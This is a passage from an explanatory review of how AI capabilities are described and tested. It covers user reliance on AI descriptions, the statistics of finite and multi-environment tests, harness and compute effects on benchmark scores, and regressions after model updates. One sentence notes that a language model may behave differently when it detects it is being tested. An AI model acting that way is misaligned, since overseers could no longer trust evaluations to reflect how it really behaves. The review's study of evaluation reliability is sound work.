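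In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose answers themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their answers, because they lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. On the questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Outside an experiment, users who doubted an answer could look it up or ask someone who knows, so matching the wording might help them more.

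More supporting material doesn't reliably correct overconfidence either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Even when they were wrong, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without help, their confidence was low.

### How much detail people can use

The descriptions in these experiments were short. Cabrera and colleagues warned people about two weak areas, Verma and colleagues described six capabilities, and Mozannar and colleagues taught seven rules for the multiple-choice questions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would cope with the hundreds of scores in a system card.

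Cabrera and colleagues recommend that a description be simple, cover only common or serious failures, and tell people what to do. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw more details of a model became worse at spotting its errors, and research showing that people start to ignore alarms they hear constantly. Their own hotel review task shows why a description should tell people what to do. "Usually wrong about reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so choose the opposite answer" is only slightly longer than "20% accurate", and it tells readers to reverse the system's answer, which most participants seem not to have worked out for themselves.

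One way to limit the detail is to show each item only when it matters. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, propose giving chatbots dashboards like those in cars. A dashboard might show whether the model is writing fiction or fact, or what age it has inferred for the user, which would be useful to know before taking its medical advice. They had not tested the idea, and they expect it will take extensive experiments to learn which readings help. An accurate reading isn't always worth showing. For example, a coding assistant's estimate of a programmer's skill could be correct but insult the programmer without helping them.

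### Reliance and stated trust

A description can change how people use a system without changing how they rate it. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, the warnings changed how people handled the woodpeckers but made no significant difference to how much they said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. Similarly, Conlon and colleagues' robot reports affected when people let the robot drive but not how much they said they trusted it.

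Relying on an AI more often doesn't always make people more accurate. In the traffic-light task, people without lessons pressed the button to use the AI's answer 16.5% of the time. People with lessons pressed it 25.5% of the time and were more accurate. People given both lessons and recommendations pressed it 66.5% of the time, but were right less often than those given only lessons.

How users rate a product is even weaker evidence that they understand it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people how well they expected to do a task with a chatbot, such as recreating a target image, and afterwards how well they thought they had done. It concludes that their evaluations reflected their expectations more than the chatbot's performance. A flattering description could therefore raise a product's ratings without helping anyone use it.

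## How much can finite tests prove, and how long does a description stay true?

Cabrera and colleagues knew how often their mock-up AI was wrong. Anyone who describes a real system has to estimate its error rate from a limited number of tests, and the system may change afterward.

Suppose the cafe robot delivers 300 randomly chosen orders without a spill. If its true spill rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean deliveries in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this reasoning in 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of language models.

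Kaur also calculates how well a clean result, with no failures, distinguishes between two possible failure rates. With 520 tests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. So a developer who claims to have halved the rate of a rare failure can't support the claim with a clean benchmark of that size.

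The 1% limit for the robot holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the situations where people will use it. If all 300 deliveries used dry glasses, they provide no evidence about wet ones. If the tester repeated 30 situations ten times each, and the robot always does the same thing in the same situation, the 300 deliveries count as only 30 tests and the limit rises to about 10%. A language model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so its test results may not apply to ordinary use.

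Abilities that a system rarely shows are just as hard to measure. One shortcut is to split a long task into stages and estimate the overall success rate from the results of each stage. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* reports that this gives steadier estimates than counting successes, but underestimates the true success rate on many real tasks.

### Many environments at once

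A tester often needs to know how a system will perform in several environments. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) treats each environment as a set of situations with their probabilities, and requires the estimated failure rate in every environment to be within ε of the true rate. It proves that if *m* environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to *m*/ε². For 20 environments and an error of five percentage points, *m*/ε² is 20/0.05² = 8,000.

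The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so 8,000 is only a rough figure. The formula pollsters use gives a similar total of up to 7,700 tests, or 385 per environment, for 95% confidence in each estimate. For 95% confidence that all 20 estimates are right, the total rises to about 18,000.

In the proof, each environment has a single question of its own, which the system fails slightly more or slightly less than half the time. A tester learns nothing about one environment from answers in another. Telling the two failure rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² attempts, so a tester with too few tests must leave at least one environment under-tested. Looking only for the worst environment doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, because any of them could be the worst.

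Real environments usually overlap. Suppose 20 cafes use the same glasses, but the share of wet ones ranges from 10% to 40%. The tester can run one set of trials in which 25% of the glasses are wet and reweight the results for each cafe. For the cafe with 40% wet glasses, each wet-glass result gets a weight of 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 and each dry-glass result a weight of 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

Wu and colleagues measure overlap by the χ²-radius, *V*, which describes how badly the best shared set of tests fits the environment it fits worst:

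$$V=\min_q\,\max_i\,\sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ(*z*) is how often situation *z* occurs in environment *i*, and *q*(*z*) is how often it occurs in the shared tests. The sum is 0 if the two match exactly, and large if something common in the environment is rare in the tests. For the 20 cafes, *V* is 0.12. For 20 environments with no situations in common, it is 19. The number of tests that suffices is

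$$n=O\!\left(\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

where δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε, and *O* again means that a constant is missing. If the tester instead handles each environment separately, the formula has *m* in place of 1 + *V*. For the cafes, a factor of 20 becomes 1.12, a saving of very roughly 18 times. Extra environments also cost little. With δ at 0.05, going from 20 cafes to 20,000 with the same range of wet glasses only about doubles the bound.

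The tester gets this saving only if they know how common each situation is in every cafe and the robot treats a wet glass the same way in all of them. A cafe chain could count its wet glasses, but a language model's developer can count only past requests and doesn't know what a new customer will ask.

### Rules that have to hold everywhere

An average failure rate is not enough to support some claims. For example, "This program can add" normally means that it gets every sum right, and no feasible number of outside tests can establish that.

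There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of whole numbers between 0 and about 4.3 billion, the range of a 32-bit number. One program might add every pair correctly, while another is wrong whenever the first number has one particular value, chosen at random. A tester who checks a billion pairs has at most a 23% chance of including that value. In the other 77% of cases, the tester sees a billion correct answers from either program, so has to give the same verdict on both. If the two programs are equally likely, the verdict will be wrong at least 38% of the time. Choosing the pairs cleverly doesn't help, because a correct answer doesn't show where the errors are.

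Wu and colleagues prove a general version with a hidden block of errors. Suppose there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the tester wants to estimate the number of errors to within *M*. If the number of tests *T* satisfies

$$T\,(2M+1)\le 2^{\,n-2}$$

then no way of choosing the tests gives a good enough estimate two-thirds of the time for every program. One might hope that a limit on the program's size would help, since a small program can't store a long list of exceptions. It doesn't, because a block of errors takes only two comparisons to describe, one for each end. The proof is about logic circuits, and the researchers expect similar results for neural networks.

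If the tester chose the pairs at random, the billion tests still support a failure rate below about three in a billion for random sums. But people don't add random numbers. A firm whose standard fee was the bad value would get every total wrong, and somebody could plant such an error on purpose.

### Structure known in advance

Tests prove much more if the tester already knows what kind of rule the system follows. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity, which can be pictured as a panel with 64 switches and a lamp that should light when an odd number of certain switches are on. If the tester knows that the lamp follows a rule of this kind, but not whether it uses the right set of switches, passing 20 random tests is nearly conclusive. A lamp that uses any wrong set gives the wrong result for exactly half of all switch combinations, so it would pass all 20 tests about once in a million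 tries. Without that knowledge, 20 passes would leave the lamp's behavior unknown for almost all of the 2⁶⁴ combinations.

Verma and colleagues' three-hypothesis method depends on assumptions of this kind, namely that the conditions form a single list and that one rule covers every can and every table. The method rules out in advance a robot that fails only with one can at table four, so a single successful pick-up is evidence about all cans. This is how 535 tests could settle a description with 100 predicates, which allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Ability profiles rely on a different assumption, that success falls smoothly as a task becomes more demanding.

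Tests can contradict such assumptions but can't prove them. For example, no general rule fitted Bramblett and colleagues' grid system. Assuming a general rule is reasonable for software that engineers wrote as a set of rules, but much less so for a neural network. Wu and colleagues suggest that anyone who certifies a capability should state the assumptions behind the claim. Verma's *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* lists, among the assumptions for the first version of the query method, that the system doesn't change, which is true of few AI products for long.

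### The same model in another configuration

A language model's success rate can change even when the model does not. Agents run inside a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, controls what it sees and stops it when it is done. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the harness or tools changed and the model did not. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a report on Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, gives an example with different prompts and settings for randomness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens a model could use on each task in *More compute, more capability*.

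| What changed | Test | Lower result | Higher result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and settings | Science questions, one model | 74% | 80% | The Decoder |
| Harness | Software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Harness | Software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Number of tools, cut from 15 to 2 | A company's agent tasks | 80% | 100% | Zhang and colleagues |
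| Token budget, raised from 2.5 to 50 million | Length of security task a recent model completes 80% of the time | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | AISI |

The task lengths in the last row are the times a skilled person would need. A larger budget doesn't help on every test; on a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a curve of results against computing effort instead of a single score. The computer running the test also affects results. Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise* reports that, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, success rates rose with the computing resources allowed, mainly because fewer runs broke down.

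Changing the harness shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 percentage points, while six leading models in one shared harness were only 4.9 points apart. But Zhang and colleagues are arguing a case, and the effect is not always so large. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks, and pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a description with an accurate pass rate could still be badly wrong about token use.

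In small comparisons, chance can also look like an effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when the agent strategy was changed. But when the researchers repeated a run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated these influences statistically, using tens of thousands of agent runs. They calculated how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the ranking would hold with other tasks and harnesses):

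$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_a n_i}}$$

The numerator, σ²_M, is the lasting variation between models. The other terms are the variation from particular harnesses suiting particular models (σ²_MA), from particular tasks suiting particular models (σ²_IM), and from everything else (σ²_e). The benchmark uses *n*ₐ harnesses and *n*ᵢ tasks. Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms. If σ²_MA is as large as σ²_M and there are two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks the tester adds.

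Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models had a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. Testing on an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. It is therefore much safer for a capability description to cover one configuration, with its model, prompt, tools and effort setting, than to cover a model in general.

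### New versions

A newer model can be better on average and still fail at things its predecessor did well. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query and compared the grades with people's. For each prompt, they changed only the model version. In one collection, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as people 56% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 36%. With another prompt, which split the judgement into several questions, the same update raised agreement from 39% to 45%.

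Across both collections, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini changed the first prompt's results from right to wrong on 28.0% of the items, nearly half of those GPT-4o Mini had got right. (The paper calls this a share of the older model's correct grades, but agreement fell by about 21 percentage points, which is possible only if it is a share of all items.) Other updates caused smaller losses. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1, but lost correct grades on 5.7% of items. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the loss was 2.3%.

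The pattern also appears outside grading. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

It would help if users could tell which answers an update had made wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in small open models. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's low confidence predicted new errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the larger question set. But users don't know which questions the old model got right, and without that information the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Other signals worked better on code and hard mathematics, and no signal worked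 best on every task.

Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A smaller difference may be due to chance. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed the model without announcing it, but two runs aren't enough to distinguish that from ordinary variation.

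Detecting a change takes many tests, even for the cafe robot. If an update lowers its pick-up rate from 70% to 60%, a tester needs about 350 attempts before the update and 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With the 50 attempts behind a description like QACE's, a tester would usually miss the drop.

### Testing only what seems to have changed

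Repeating every test after every update takes a lot of work. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) developed a method that takes less work for systems that already have a description. In their example, a rover can collect a rock sample if its battery is at least half full. After an update it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will plan for samples it can't collect.

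The method starts with the old description and a short record of what the updated system does. A new ability is easy to notice because the system does something the old description rules out. A lost ability is harder to notice because the record contains only actions that worked. The researchers therefore have the system reach its goals in as few steps as possible, and compare its route with the shortest one the old description allows. If the rover recharges before collecting a rock, but under the old description it could have collected the rock immediately, something about collecting rocks has probably changed.

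Each entry in the description is one predicate in the conditions or effects of one action. The program marks the suspect entries as unknown, then tests each one with the three-hypothesis method and keeps the rest of the old description.

Nayyar and colleagues tried this on six planning problems, with a record of only ten actions for each. They created the "updates" by altering entries at random. The table gives the average number of tests for three of the problems when half the entries had changed. The last column gives the number that the group's earlier method, which starts from nothing, needed to reach the same accuracy.

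| Problem | Entries | Tests when updating | Tests when starting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot that moves balls) | 20 | 6.5 | 15 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 52 | 11.4 | 40 |
| Rovers | 402 | 61 | 316 |

The number of tests rose with the amount of change, so small updates need fewer tests. This saving reduces accuracy, because the program treats an old entry as true unless something in the record conflicts with it, and a user would see no difference between an entry that was tested and one that was only kept. When more than half the entries had changed, the updated description was at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems, while the earlier method gets everything right if it runs to the end.

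The method also needs the vocabulary to stay the same, so it couldn't show that an updated gripper had begun to slip on wet glass if "wet" was not already a predicate. It saves tests only when an update changes just a few entries, as when an engineer alters a battery threshold. Yu and colleagues, and Sheng and Lu, studied updates that changed individual answers in ways that were hard to predict. A tester who checked only the changes visible in a short record would miss many of the resulting errors.
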